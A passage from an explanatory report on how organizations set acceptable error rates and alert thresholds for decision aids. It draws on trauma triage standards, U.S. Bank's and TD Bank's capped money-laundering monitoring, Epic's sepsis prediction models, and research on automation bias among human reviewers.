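The undertriage rate also depends on who counts as seriously injured. Researchers commonly use the Injury Severity Score, which is the sum of the squares of the three highest injury grades from different regions of the body. A score of 16 or more counts as major trauma. One grade-4 injury is enough (4² = 16), but injuries of grades 3, 2 and 1 are not (9 + 4 + 1 = 14). Hospitals usually calculate the score after the patient has gone home, because it requires every diagnosis. Researchers who use it are therefore judging the triage decision with information that nobody had at the time.

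The 2014 manual also extended the terms to the trauma center's decision about whether to call the full trauma team to meet the patient. Here undertriage means that a seriously injured patient arrived without the full team waiting. This is usually less serious than sending the patient to the wrong hospital, since surgeons are close by and can still be called.

*Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients* (Dunham, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calculated undertriage in several ways for the same 2,076 patients at a trauma center in Youngstown, Ohio. Some patients got a full team, some a partial team, and others only a consultation.

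| Patients counted as undertriaged | Denominator | Undertriage |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 16 or more, no full team | All patients with a score of 16 or more | 64.2% |
| Score of 16 or more, consultation only | All patients with a score of 16 or more | 38.6% |
| Score of 16 or more, no full team | All patients without a full team | 21.7% |
| Score of 16 or more, consultation only | All consultation patients | 21.1% |
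| The same, and died or had a long stay | All consultation patients | 9.8% |
| The same, and died | All consultation patients | 1.5% |

The 21.7% figure comes from the formula in the College's manual. Its denominator includes every patient with minor injuries for whom the hospital rightly did not call the full team. A hospital could therefore lower its undertriage rate by treating more of these patients, even if it missed just as many serious injuries.

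Davis and colleagues studied a trauma center in Fresno, California, where staff followed their criteria for calling the team, adapted from the College's own, in 99% of cases. The College's formula still gave 24% undertriage and 45% overtriage. As a share of all seriously injured patients, undertriage was 55%. Yet only 4% of the "undertriaged" patients died, compared with 13% of the "overtriaged" ones. Most of the overtriaged patients who died had arrived dead or dying. Doctors never had time to record all their injuries, so their scores were low and the formula counted calling the full team for them as a false positive.

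This result comes from one hospital, where researchers were assessing their own triage. But it shows that a center can almost perfectly follow the College's criteria for calling the team and still miss the College's target by a wide margin.

### Whether meeting the target saves lives

Dunham and colleagues pooled seven published studies that used the formula in the table's first row. Undertriage averaged 52.2% and ranged from 15.3% to 84.6%, and none of the seven met the 5% goal. The results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital. The studies also looked at calls for the full team, so their results do not show that ambulances take half of all seriously injured people to the wrong hospital.

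Jammula, Bradburn and colleagues (2018), in *The magic number*, tested whether trauma centers that met the undertriage goal had lower death rates. They used data on 404,315 patients at 27 Pennsylvania centers from 2003 to 2015, and counted a patient as undertriaged only if the injuries were severe and the center had not activated its trauma team. By this narrower definition, undertriage ranged from zero to 20.5% across the centers, and 15 of them met the goal. About 5.2% of patients died both at those 15 centers and at the other 12. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death at centers that met the goal were 1.06 times those at the others (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.33).

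That is fair evidence against treating 5% as a line between safe and unsafe trauma centers, but weaker evidence that undertriage is harmless. The interval is compatible with 15% lower odds of death at the centers that met the goal, and the comparison covers all patients, so the average could easily hide a benefit to the few who were undertriaged. The study also did not include people whom ambulances took to ordinary hospitals, and other evidence suggests that undertriage harms them. Davis and colleagues cite a study of 1,112 patients in which the odds of death were 3.8 times as high for those not first taken to a trauma center. Newgard and colleagues cite one in which seriously injured adults had 20% lower hospital mortality at the most specialized centers. Findings are mixed on whether the most specialized centers help older adults.

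### What the grounds imply for a new aid

Suppose a company offers ambulance services an AI aid that misses 10% of serious injuries (undertriage) and sends 30% of lightly injured patients to trauma centers (overtriage). The aid fails the professional standard of 5% undertriage. But in a systematic review that Newgard and colleagues cite, the existing criteria had 14% to 34% undertriage and 12% to 31% overtriage, so the aid would miss fewer serious injuries than current practice does.

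By Fischhoff's argument, a service choosing between the aid and its current practice should probably take the aid, even if the aid misses a target, because its crews miss that target by more. The service should also consider other options, such as the same aid with a lower threshold, and check which humans the aid has outperformed. In one study reviewed by Barraco and colleagues, paramedics relying on their own judgment missed 9% of major injuries and overtriaged 40% of the other patients (91% sensitivity and 60% specificity). Compared with those paramedics, the aid would miss slightly more injuries but cause fewer unnecessary trips.

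The mix of patients also matters. Nationally, about half of seriously injured older adults are treated outside trauma centers, according to Newgard and colleagues, and in some studies undertriage of children is as high as 51%. An aid tested mainly on young adults could look better than current practice only because its test cases were easier. An aid for ambulance crews would also leave out many patients, since ambulances carry only 18% of injured Americans who need an emergency department, according to an estimate cited in *Undertriage of major trauma patients in the US emergency departments*.

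Applying the cost rule gives a different answer. When an expert panel revised the ambulance criteria in 2011, it required that at least 20% of the patients who met a new criterion be seriously injured. By the algebra in the previous section, a 20% threshold treats a miss as four times as bad as an unnecessary trip. A criterion that barely passed would be wrong about 80% of the patients it flagged, far above the College's 35% limit. The list as a whole can do better than its weakest criterion, but the panel and the College still seem to have judged the harm of an unnecessary trip rather differently. The 2021 panel dropped the 20% rule because that share depends on how common serious injury is, and adopted measures unaffected by it.

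To apply the British test, a service would need to know how much burden each further reduction in undertriage would add. One study in Barraco and colleagues' review used CRAMS, a score based on circulation, breathing, the abdomen, movement and speech, in which lower scores mean a worse condition. Flagging patients who scored below 7 gave 33% sensitivity and 96% specificity. Flagging those who scored below 9 raised sensitivity to 93% but lowered specificity to 30%. If 100 of 1,000 injured people had serious injuries, the higher cutoff would catch 60 more of them and send 594 more lightly injured people to trauma centers, or about 10 unnecessary trips for each extra serious injury caught.

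Suppose also that a trauma center reduces a seriously injured patient's risk of death from 10% to 8%, in line with the 20% reduction above. The service would then have to redirect 50 such patients, and make about 500 unnecessary trips, to save one life. A region with spare beds could hardly call those trips grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but a region whose only trauma center is already full might reasonably do so, because the extra patients would delay care for everyone else. Two regions that use the same aid can therefore justify different undertriage rates under the British test, but not under a single national target.

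Estimates of how much capacity trauma centers would need to add vary widely. Davis and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania study suggesting that meeting the 5% goal would require a fivefold increase, and a national study estimating that taking all undertriaged patients would require a 51% increase. The 51% figure appears to cover only the seriously injured patients now treated elsewhere. Until crews can identify those patients reliably, they would also have to bring in many people with minor injuries.

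### When almost everyone misses the standard

If nearly every organization misses a trauma care standard, the standard may be too strict. The score may also count the wrong patients, as it seems to have done in Fresno. Or crews may be failing many patients who would have done better in a trauma center, in which case the standard is right and practice is bad. Somebody has to look at what happened to the missed patients to tell which explanation is correct, because the failure rate alone is not enough.

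Davis and colleagues did this for the undertriaged patients in Fresno. Of the 58 who needed abdominal surgery, 44 had it within four hours of admission. The researchers judged 11 of the other 14 delays justified, for example because the patient had refused consent or because doctors had first tried to avoid an operation. That left three unjustified delays among 1,256 undertriaged patients, although the count covers only one kind of operation. This result suggests that the 24% rate greatly overstated the harm at this hospital. It does not show that undertriage by ambulance crews is acceptable, because their patients may have no trauma surgeon nearby.

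A standard that almost everyone misses also no longer distinguishes good organizations from bad ones, though it can still prompt useful work. Under the 2014 manual, a trauma center could be marked deficient for failing to review its possible triage errors every quarter. These reviews may protect patients better than the 5% figure does, because reviewers find the specific cases where a delay mattered.

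The easiest response is to change the definition of undertriage. Dunham and colleagues suggest that, among consultation patients, severe injury should count only if the patient also died or had a long stay, with staff checking the medical records. At Youngstown that would reduce the rate from 21.1% to 9.8% without changing anybody's care. This would loosen the limit on misses, but it would not be drift if the hospital recorded its reasons. The researchers' reasons are that the consultation patients were older, had less severe injuries and died less often than those who got a team. The drawback is that the new definition leaves out seriously injured patients who recovered quickly despite a bad decision, so the hospital could learn less from its near misses.

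A service buying an aid can avoid some of these problems by setting two figures in advance. The first is the rate the aid must meet before it goes into use, based on how the service's own crews perform on the same patients. The second is a longer-term goal, which the service revises when a better option appears. Both figures need a written definition of serious injury and a stated denominator. If a contract said only "undertriage below 5%", a vendor with results like Youngstown's could meet it by counting only deaths, while the hospital's staff would find 64% if they counted every severely injured patient who was treated without a full team.

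## Thresholds set by how many alerts staff can review

An organization that has agreed on an acceptable error rate may still lack the staff to meet it, because someone, such as an investigator, nurse or laboratory technician, has to review each flag. The organization can keep this work manageable with a capacity cap, which means setting the threshold so that the aid produces no more flags than staff can review. The tuberculosis team in Tondo applied a capacity cap when it first raised its threshold.

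### The quantile rule

Suppose an aid scores *N* cases a month and staff can review *K* of them, so they can review a share *C* = *K* ÷ *N*. If they take the highest scores first, the threshold is

*t*_cap = the (1 − *C*) quantile of the scores

which means the score that a share 1 − *C* of all cases fall below. Staff who can review 5% of cases will see those above the 95th percentile. The formula contains no term for the harm of a miss or of a false positive.

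Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, combine the cap with the threshold an organization would prefer if it had unlimited staff, and use whichever is higher:

*t* = max(*t*_preferred, *t*_cap)

The switch comes at what they call the critical capacity, the share of cases that score at or above the preferred threshold. In the 10,000-case example from the first section, the lower threshold flags 1,140 cases, so the critical capacity is 11.4%. The organization can use its preferred threshold unless staff can review less than that, in which case it has to raise the threshold until they can review every flagged case.

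Suppose the agency in that example has just enough staff to review 1,140 flags a month, and its caseload doubles to 20,000 while the base rate stays at 2%. The share it can review falls from 11.4% to 5.7%, which raises the threshold almost to the higher setting in the first section's table. The last column below uses that higher setting.

| | 10,000 cases | 20,000 cases, same threshold | 20,000 cases, same staff |
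|---|---|---|---|
| Flags to review | 1,140 | 2,280 | 1,024 |
| Hits | 160 | 320 | 240 |
| Misses | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| False positives | 980 | 1,960 | 784 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 14% | 23% |

Misses quadruple when the caseload doubles, even though nobody at the agency has decided that missing a real case matters less. If the software lists the top 1,140 scores each month, this happens without anyone changing a setting.

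The agency's managers might well think things are improving, because their staff now find 240 real cases a month instead of 160, and 23% of flags turn out to be real instead of 14%. Only someone who estimates how many real cases fall below the threshold would see the loss.

If the agency kept the old threshold, it would have to review 1,256 more flags a month and would find 80 more real cases. It could use the cost rule to decide whether those cases justify hiring more reviewers, but a cap lets it set a threshold without considering that question.

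A cap also keeps the number of alerts from rising when real cases become more common. If fraud doubles while the number of payments stays the same, a bank that follows the cost rule will flag more payments, while a bank already at its cap will flag the same number and miss more fraud.

Singh and colleagues tested their rule on public data about income, reoffending and diabetes, assuming staff could review at most 25% of cases. This cap determined the threshold in 80.8% of 9,000 simulated configurations. That figure depends heavily on the setup, because in their main comparison the method would have flagged about 99% of people without a cap. A more general result is that the cap determined the threshold more often as misses were given more weight, from 32% of configurations at the lowest weight tested to all of them at high weights. Beyond that point, increasing the weight further would not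 change any decisions unless the organization hired more reviewers. Average sensitivity rose with capacity, from about 26% when staff could handle 10% of cases to 68% when they could handle 40%.

### U.S. Bank's alert limits

American banks must look for signs of money laundering and file a suspicious activity report when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves illegal funds. A real case here is one the bank should have reported, whether or not a crime is proven.

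U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the country, spent about ten years limiting the number of alerts its monitoring produced based on how many its staff could review. The evidence is unusually good because its parent company accepted a detailed Statement of Facts as true in a 2018 agreement with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

In 2004 the bank installed a commercial monitoring program called SearchSpace. One part, the Security Blanket, scored transactions every month by how unusual they were for the customer. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set it to produce a fixed number of alerts a month instead of every alert above a chosen level of risk. The quota fell from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown. A second part used 22 rules, called Queries, to look for particular warning signs. The bank capped the number of alerts from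 the six rules that usually produced the most.

The bank said it cut the Security Blanket quota so that investigators could concentrate on Queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. But it also capped the Queries that produced the most alerts, so it did not review everything they found, which weakens that explanation. It left the reason for those caps out of the minutes. As early as 2005, an internal document described the alert limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels" and listed this as a risk.

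On December 1, 2009, the officer in charge of the bank's anti-money-laundering work sent the chief compliance officer a memo asking for more staff. Suspicious activity reports were on course to be 47% above their 2007 level and law enforcement inquiries 123% above theirs, while staffing had grown by 15.6%. The officer described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin". The officer also reported the results of below-threshold testing, in which investigators reviewed a small sample of cases that fell just below the threshold. Of 47 such cases, 17 (36%, misstated in the memo as 26%) had led to a report. The chief compliance officer did not reply. The officer sent a similar memo the following April, and some months later the bank hired two investigators.

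Over the whole period of testing, the share of sampled alerts that led to a report was often well above 25%. In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests told the officer that the share over the past year had been between 30% and 80%, depending on the Query. The average was 50%, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives the reports.

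As in the section on costs, we can work backwards from these rates to how a bank weighs unnecessary reviews against missed reports. If half of the next alerts in line deserve a report and the bank still declines to review them, it is treating one unnecessary review as roughly as bad as one missed report. Where the rate was 80%, it was treating an unnecessary review as about four times as bad. A bank would probably struggle to defend either ratio to a regulator.

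Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but had nobody to review the extra alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most customers found by testing would later cross the threshold anyway. The analysis behind this claim used a small sample, put the share at less than half, and didn't account for the delay before those customers crossed. The main reason, which the employee who prepared the minutes deliberately left out, was that the tests kept revealing reportable activity that the bank lacked the resources to investigate.

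### Concealment and the later review

The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had repeatedly warned bank officials against fitting the monitoring to the size of the staff. In 2008 and 2010 the bank gave the regulator documents showing monthly alert targets and test results, but officials did not disclose that the bank set the limits according to its resources, even when examiners asked how it managed its alerts. After the bank hired new compliance officers in 2012, the former chief compliance officer, who still oversaw the program, told them that the regulator already knew this. In 2013 the same executive removed references to the alert caps from a presentation the new officers had drafted for the chief executive. The caps came to light in 2014, after the regulator assigned a new examiner who had once worked at the bank.

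In February 2013, after a new anti-money-laundering officer ordered an end to the Security Blanket quota, staff replaced it with fixed score thresholds. They chose thresholds that would reproduce the old limit, and the system continued to produce roughly 500 alerts a month, with a range of 380 to 610. An outsider checking the settings would have seen ordinary score thresholds, and would have had to ask how the bank chose them to learn that they were set to limit alerts to what staff could review.

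The bank later reanalyzed transactions from the six months before it fixed these problems. This produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 suspicious activity reports, covering about $719 million. The caps account for only some of these, because the review also covered transfers that the bank had handled for Western Union customers without monitoring them. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late reports, worth $318 million, to suppressed alerts.

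Only about one in 11 of the additional alerts led to a report, compared with between a quarter and four fifths in the tests. A drop like this is expected when a score ranks cases reasonably well, because the tests sampled alerts just below the threshold while the review went much further down. The high rates in the tests were therefore good evidence for lowering the thresholds, but poor evidence of how far to lower them. At one report for every 11 alerts, continuing to review them makes sense if a missed report is more than about ten times as bad as an unnecessary review. A bank could reasonably argue about that ratio, but it would have to do so openly.

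U.S. Bancorp paid $528 million, and prosecutors deferred the charges for two years, according to their press release, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. The payment also covered the Western Union transfers and the bank's failure to report a customer who ran an illegal lending business, so how much of it was for the caps alone is unclear.

The bank came to tolerate more missed suspicious activity, first gradually and then suddenly. The cuts from 1,500 alerts to 500 took about five years, and each had a written reason. The Query caps were closer to drift, since the minutes give no reason for them. But "drift" is too mild a word for what happened after the tests showed what the caps were missing, because managers then knew that the bank was failing to report suspicious activity. Ending the tests was a single, deliberate decision, and the explanation recorded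 for it was false.

### TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth largest in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to charges that also arose from underfunded monitoring. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true, executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm" in which budgets were not supposed to grow from year to year. The bank made no substantive update to its monitoring system from 2014 to 2022, although its business grew and became riskier.

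The cause resembles that at U.S. Bank, but TD Bank's main failure was leaving whole types of transactions out of its automated monitoring, including most checks and all domestic payments through the clearinghouse that handles direct deposits and many bills. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it monitored only about 8% of its transaction volume, leaving $18.3 trillion unmonitored. The excluded transactions never received a score, so no alert threshold applied to them. Below-threshold testing would not have found the problem either, because it samples cases that the system has already examined.

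FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes something closer to a shortage of reviewers at TD Bank. The teams that reviewed alerts had long backlogs from 2016 to 2019, and the bank had fewer anti-money-laundering staff in 2022 than in 2020 even though alerts were still increasing. (TD Bank neither admitted nor denied the parts of this account that go beyond its guilty plea.) The shortage led to late reviews, whereas at U.S. Bank it mostly kept alerts from reaching an investigator. Late reviews are at least visible, and reports to TD Bank's boards consistently showed the alert teams in "red" status, which indicated a significant backlog. A cap on alerts that works as intended leaves no backlog, so it gives no such warning.

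The two cases also differ in how far they count as drift. The Department of Justice's case summary, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, describes the exclusions as intentional, so they were a choice to tolerate misses. The years without an update while the business changed are a better example of drift. White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ's First Money Laundering Plea* reports that TD Bank's plea requires it to test its monitoring thresholds periodically. That would guard against a repeat of what happened at U.S. Bank, but addressing TD Bank's own failure required a list of everything the system did not monitor.

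### The first Epic sepsis model

Hospital staff also have limited attention for alerts about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient seems to be developing sepsis. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

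Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis, and published the results as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They used a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the model produced alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations and missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Its sensitivity was 33%, less than twice the roughly 18% expected from choosing the same number of hospitalizations at random.

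Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would produce fewer false positives. It's true that a team dedicated to checking on patients can handle more alerts than a nurse with other duties. But the reply doesn't answer the criticism, because changing the threshold would not have raised the area under the curve. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more than the two thirds of sepsis cases the model already missed, while a lower one would have meant alerts on more than 18% of hospitalizations.

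The company also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That benefit would have come with alerts in roughly 38 hospitalizations for each such patient. Epic and the researchers also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the researchers think define sepsis too imprecisely to be useful to a hospital.

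### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four health systems that had adopted the new version. They compared the systems at the score that gave each one a sensitivity of 60%. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

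| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Visits with an alert (approximate) | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |

The new model is clearly better than the old one, which had a positive predictive value of only 7% to 14% at these four systems at the same sensitivity. The update therefore removed about half of the alerts without missing more cases. But maintaining that sensitivity takes much more review work at some systems than at others. If each system could review 5% of its visits, MetroHealth could run the model at about 60% sensitivity, while Michigan would have to ignore most of its alerts or raise its threshold and miss many more cases.

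A threshold chosen at one hospital could work badly at another. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and at Michigan's threshold of 14, Emory would get far more alerts than it needed to catch 60%. Epic suggests 25 as a starting point for a hospital's own evaluation, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. When they tried 25 at three hospitals around Boston, using the version of the model without local adjustment, sensitivity was 62% and positive predictive value was 14.5%.

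The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if a blood count has not come back, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour before a blood count came back. These made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as misses would lower sensitivity to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Doctors may have recognized many of these patients without help, but, as with TD Bank's checks, no threshold could have flagged them.

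The apparent workload depends on whether one counts patients or alerts. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can cross the threshold many times. Across the four systems, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The number falls to between 4 and 8 if an alert counts as correct whenever sepsis develops later in the same stay. In the Boston study, there were about 6 false alerts for each true one when the researchers counted each hospitalization once, and about 24 when they counted individual predictions. A hospital that plans its staffing from the per-patient figure could underestimate how many alerts its staff will have to review.

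These studies show why staff would want to raise the threshold, because most alerts are false and too many false alarms make people respond less to all alerts. None of the studies describes a hospital that raised its threshold year after year. Finding out whether hospitals have done so would require records of their past settings.

### Silencing repeated alerts

Hospitals can also reduce the number of alerts without changing the threshold, by pausing alerts about a patient for a set time after each one. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause and found that it substantially reduced the total number of alerts, but the share that were correct remained low.

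Silencing can hide the most important alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour rule, the area under the curve for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to chance. They explain that patients who develop sepsis often set off an alert too early, and the silence then covers the hours just before sepsis begins. The harm would probably be smaller on a ward where the first alert led nurses to watch the patient closely. It would be greatest where staff dismissed the first alert as false, and those staff would also want silencing the most.

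U.S. Bank had a rule of this kind. Once a Query had produced an alert on an account, the system suppressed new ones for 90 days, however suspicious the later activity looked and even if the first alert had led to a report. A review of three Queries in 2013 found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been productive, according to FinCEN.

In both settings, the rule treats a second alert as a repeat of the first. A system could instead alert again when the score rises well above its earlier level or a new kind of warning sign appears. That would bring back some false alarms, so a hospital should test it on past patients first. Either way, a silencing rule makes more misses possible, so an organization that reports only its threshold leaves out part of its error policy.

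### When a cap is defensible

The usual defense of a capacity cap is that an alert is useless if nobody can review it. For example, U.S. Bank's wire-transfer monitoring flagged more than 57,000 customers in June 2013 (some perhaps counted twice), and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them. Flagging the rest did nothing to stop money laundering. Removing every cap would not have helped much by itself either, since a later review produced about 4,000 extra alerts a month and the bank had 32 investigators in 2012.

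Some evidence from hospitals suggests that the benefit of an alert depends on how staff respond. *From Sentiment to Signal* (Martin-Loeches and Cai, 2026) cites an evaluation of a different sepsis warning system that monitored 590,736 patients. Among patients with an alert, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did. The comparison adjusted for differences between the patients, but busy wards may differ in ways the adjustment missed.

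The defense is sound for a given day. If staff can review only 100 cases, reviewing the 100 with the highest scores will find the most real ones, provided the scores rank cases well. But the defense treats the number of staff as fixed, and over a year or two the organization usually decides that number. The team in Tondo may have had no way to enlarge its laboratory. But U.S. Bank had more than $340 billion in assets in 2012, and after regulators intervened it expanded the staff whose work includes investigating alerts to 228 people.

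Banks also have less freedom here than the defense implies. Under the guidance that applied to U.S. Bank, management had to set thresholds to fit the bank's risks and then assign enough staff to review the resulting alerts. A cap based on staffing reverses that order. No bank can investigate everything, but a sensible place to stop is where the next alert is too unlikely to be real to justify the cost of reviewing it. If half the cases just below a bank's threshold warrant a suspicious activity report, the bank has stopped well short of that point.

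Ending the tests was probably the most damaging step at U.S. Bank, because they provided evidence for hiring more staff. An organization that caps alerts needs to reserve a small share of reviews for cases below the threshold, so that managers know what the staff shortage is causing them to miss. The tests took little labor. According to the first memo, only 47 cases had been reviewed by October 2009.

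### Agreeing on an alert budget in advance

Martin-Loeches and Cai propose that hospitals set the number of alerts before anyone trains the model. They imagine an intensive care unit with 20 beds, where a warning system scores each patient six times a day. If 5% of those 120 daily scores set off an alert, staff will get six alerts a day, or about 2,190 a year. With a positive predictive value of 20%, about five of the six will be false. If the unit will tolerate only two alerts a day and wants at least one in three to be worth acting on, the system may raise an alert on at most 1.7% of scores, and its positive predictive value must be at least 33%.

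Developers would then look for the model that catches the most real cases within that budget, instead of building a model and then choosing a threshold. This resembles the Neyman-Pearson approach, except that the limit applies to all flags, not just false ones. Martin-Loeches and Cai stress that their numbers are only an illustration. A real budget would depend on staffing, how disruptive the alerts are, and how much harm a missed case would do, and they expect each unit to revise its budget with experience.

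Unlike what happened at U.S. Bank, agreeing on a budget early lets the people who will answer the alerts take part in an open decision. However, the two numbers in the example don't limit how many patients the system misses. If the unit gets two alerts a day and one in three is real, the system finds two deteriorating patients every three days. That is two thirds of them if one patient a day deteriorates, but only about two ninths if three do, and the unit is within its budget either way. The agreement therefore also needs to set the lowest sensitivity the unit will accept. If no available model can meet all three requirements, the hospital has to add staff, accept more misses on the record, or do without the system.

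Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York, has used a similar process for alerts based on questionnaires patients fill in at home. The alerts follow simple rules about reported symptoms, not a prediction model. Strachna, Asan and Stetson (2022), in *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings*, report that groups of doctors, nurses and office staff set the thresholds, considering the likely workload before launch and returning to the question many times afterward. About 8% of questionnaires set off an alert. Staff reviewed every alert, with a median response time of one hour during business hours and 22 hours at weekends.

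Managers once noticed in their workload figures that many patients were triggering pain alerts the day after surgery. The staff judged such pain to be normal and turned off the alerts for certain questions during the first two or three days. This loosened the threshold, because the center accepted a higher risk of missing a patient whose early pain signaled a complication. Workload prompted the change, but staff justified it with a clinical judgment that other doctors could check. Strachna and colleagues measured alerts and response times but not the complications that went unflagged, so the evidence that the new rule was safe is weaker than the evidence that it saved work.

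An alert budget can also become outdated, like a quota. If the imagined intensive care unit grew from 20 beds to 30 and kept its limit of two alerts a day, the share of scores that could trigger an alert would fall from 1.7% to 1.1%, and the threshold would rise without another meeting. The unit could avoid this by setting its budget as alerts per nurse or per bed, and by deciding in advance how many patients would lead it to hire staff or reconsider how many misses it accepts.

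## Human review as a reason to tolerate more errors

Organizations often defend a high false positive rate by saying that a person checks every flag before anyone acts on it and rejects most of the false ones. They argue that false positives therefore do little harm, so the organization can lower the threshold to catch more real cases.

The argument's first two steps describe a workflow, so an outsider can check them by finding out who does what. Checking that reviewers reject most false flags is harder, because someone has to find out later which flags were false. The argument also doesn't justify tolerating more misses. Reviewers who see only flagged cases can't catch the ones the aid missed, and they may wrongly clear some of the real cases it found.

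### How good reviewers have to be

At its lower threshold, the agency with 10,000 cases had 160 hits and 980 false positives. If reviewers reject a share *r* of the false positives (their catch rate), 980 × (1 − *r*) remain after review. The table generously assumes that reviewers never reject a real case.

| Catch rate | False positives left | Share of confirmed cases that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
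| 0% | 980 | 86% |
| 50% | 490 | 75% |
| 70% | 294 | 65% |
| 90% | 98 | 38% |
| 98% | 20 | 11% |

Reviewers start with about six false flags for every real one, so even if they catch nine in ten of the false flags, more than a third of the people they confirm as real cases will have been flagged wrongly.

The catch rate may also depend on the threshold. Suppose the agency starts at the higher threshold, which gives 512 flags, 392 of them false, and its reviewers catch all but 39 of the false ones, a catch rate of 90%. The agency then moves to the lower threshold, expecting reviewers to handle the extra flags. If the catch rate stayed at 90%, the agency would confirm 59 more false cases than before the move, and up to 40 more real ones. But the same reviewers now have less than half as much time for each flag. If their catch rate falls to 70%, they will confirm 255 more false cases than before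 the move, and still no more than 40 additional real ones.

A high catch rate doesn't prove that review is careful either. Reviewers who dismissed nine in ten flags without reading them would also catch 90% of the false ones, but they would dismiss 144 of the 160 real cases too. An organization therefore needs to know both the share of false flags its reviewers reject and the share of real ones they reject.

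### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation with too little checking, which means reviewers catch fewer errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI programs that audit software, draws on older research on people to distinguish two results of this bias, errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem the aid did not flag. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributed over-reliance on automation to how people divide their attention. If that is right, telling busy reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to help much by itself.

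In recent experiments, doctors resisted some but not all bad advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer and its cited sources. They judged whether the sources supported that answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

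The 48 cases in which the physician was right and the AI was wrong matter most for the argument about review. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them (65%). They did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the experimenters did not assign supportive citations at random, so the more persuasive wrong answers may have come with harder questions. Still, the pattern is worrying for any organization whose aid presents reasons along with its flags, because reviewers seem to be weakest against errors that look well supported.

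Chanda and colleagues point out that the physicians did not defer blindly, which would have brought the 65% close to zero. The physicians also had better conditions than most reviewers, since they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. On the other hand, the AI ran on Llama 4 Scout, which was far from the best model available by 2026. A stronger model would make fewer errors for reviewers to catch, but its arguments for them might be more convincing.

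In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in tissue images were tumor cells, with and without AI advice. The advice moved an expert's estimate across a 25% cut-off in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and overturning a correct judgment in 38. The researchers report the 38 reversals as an automation bias rate of about 7%, but the denominator includes assessments in which the advice was right or agreed with the expert. The rate must have been higher among cases where wrong advice contradicted a correct first estimate. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse. The sample was too small for the researchers to go beyond descriptive statistics.

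Reviewers can also err by rejecting good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials, published from 2024 to 2026, in which physicians worked with AI on diagnosis or patient care. The combination of physician and AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone in any of them. The paper also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when they were shown a visual explanation of each recommendation.

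### Alarm fatigue and rare cases

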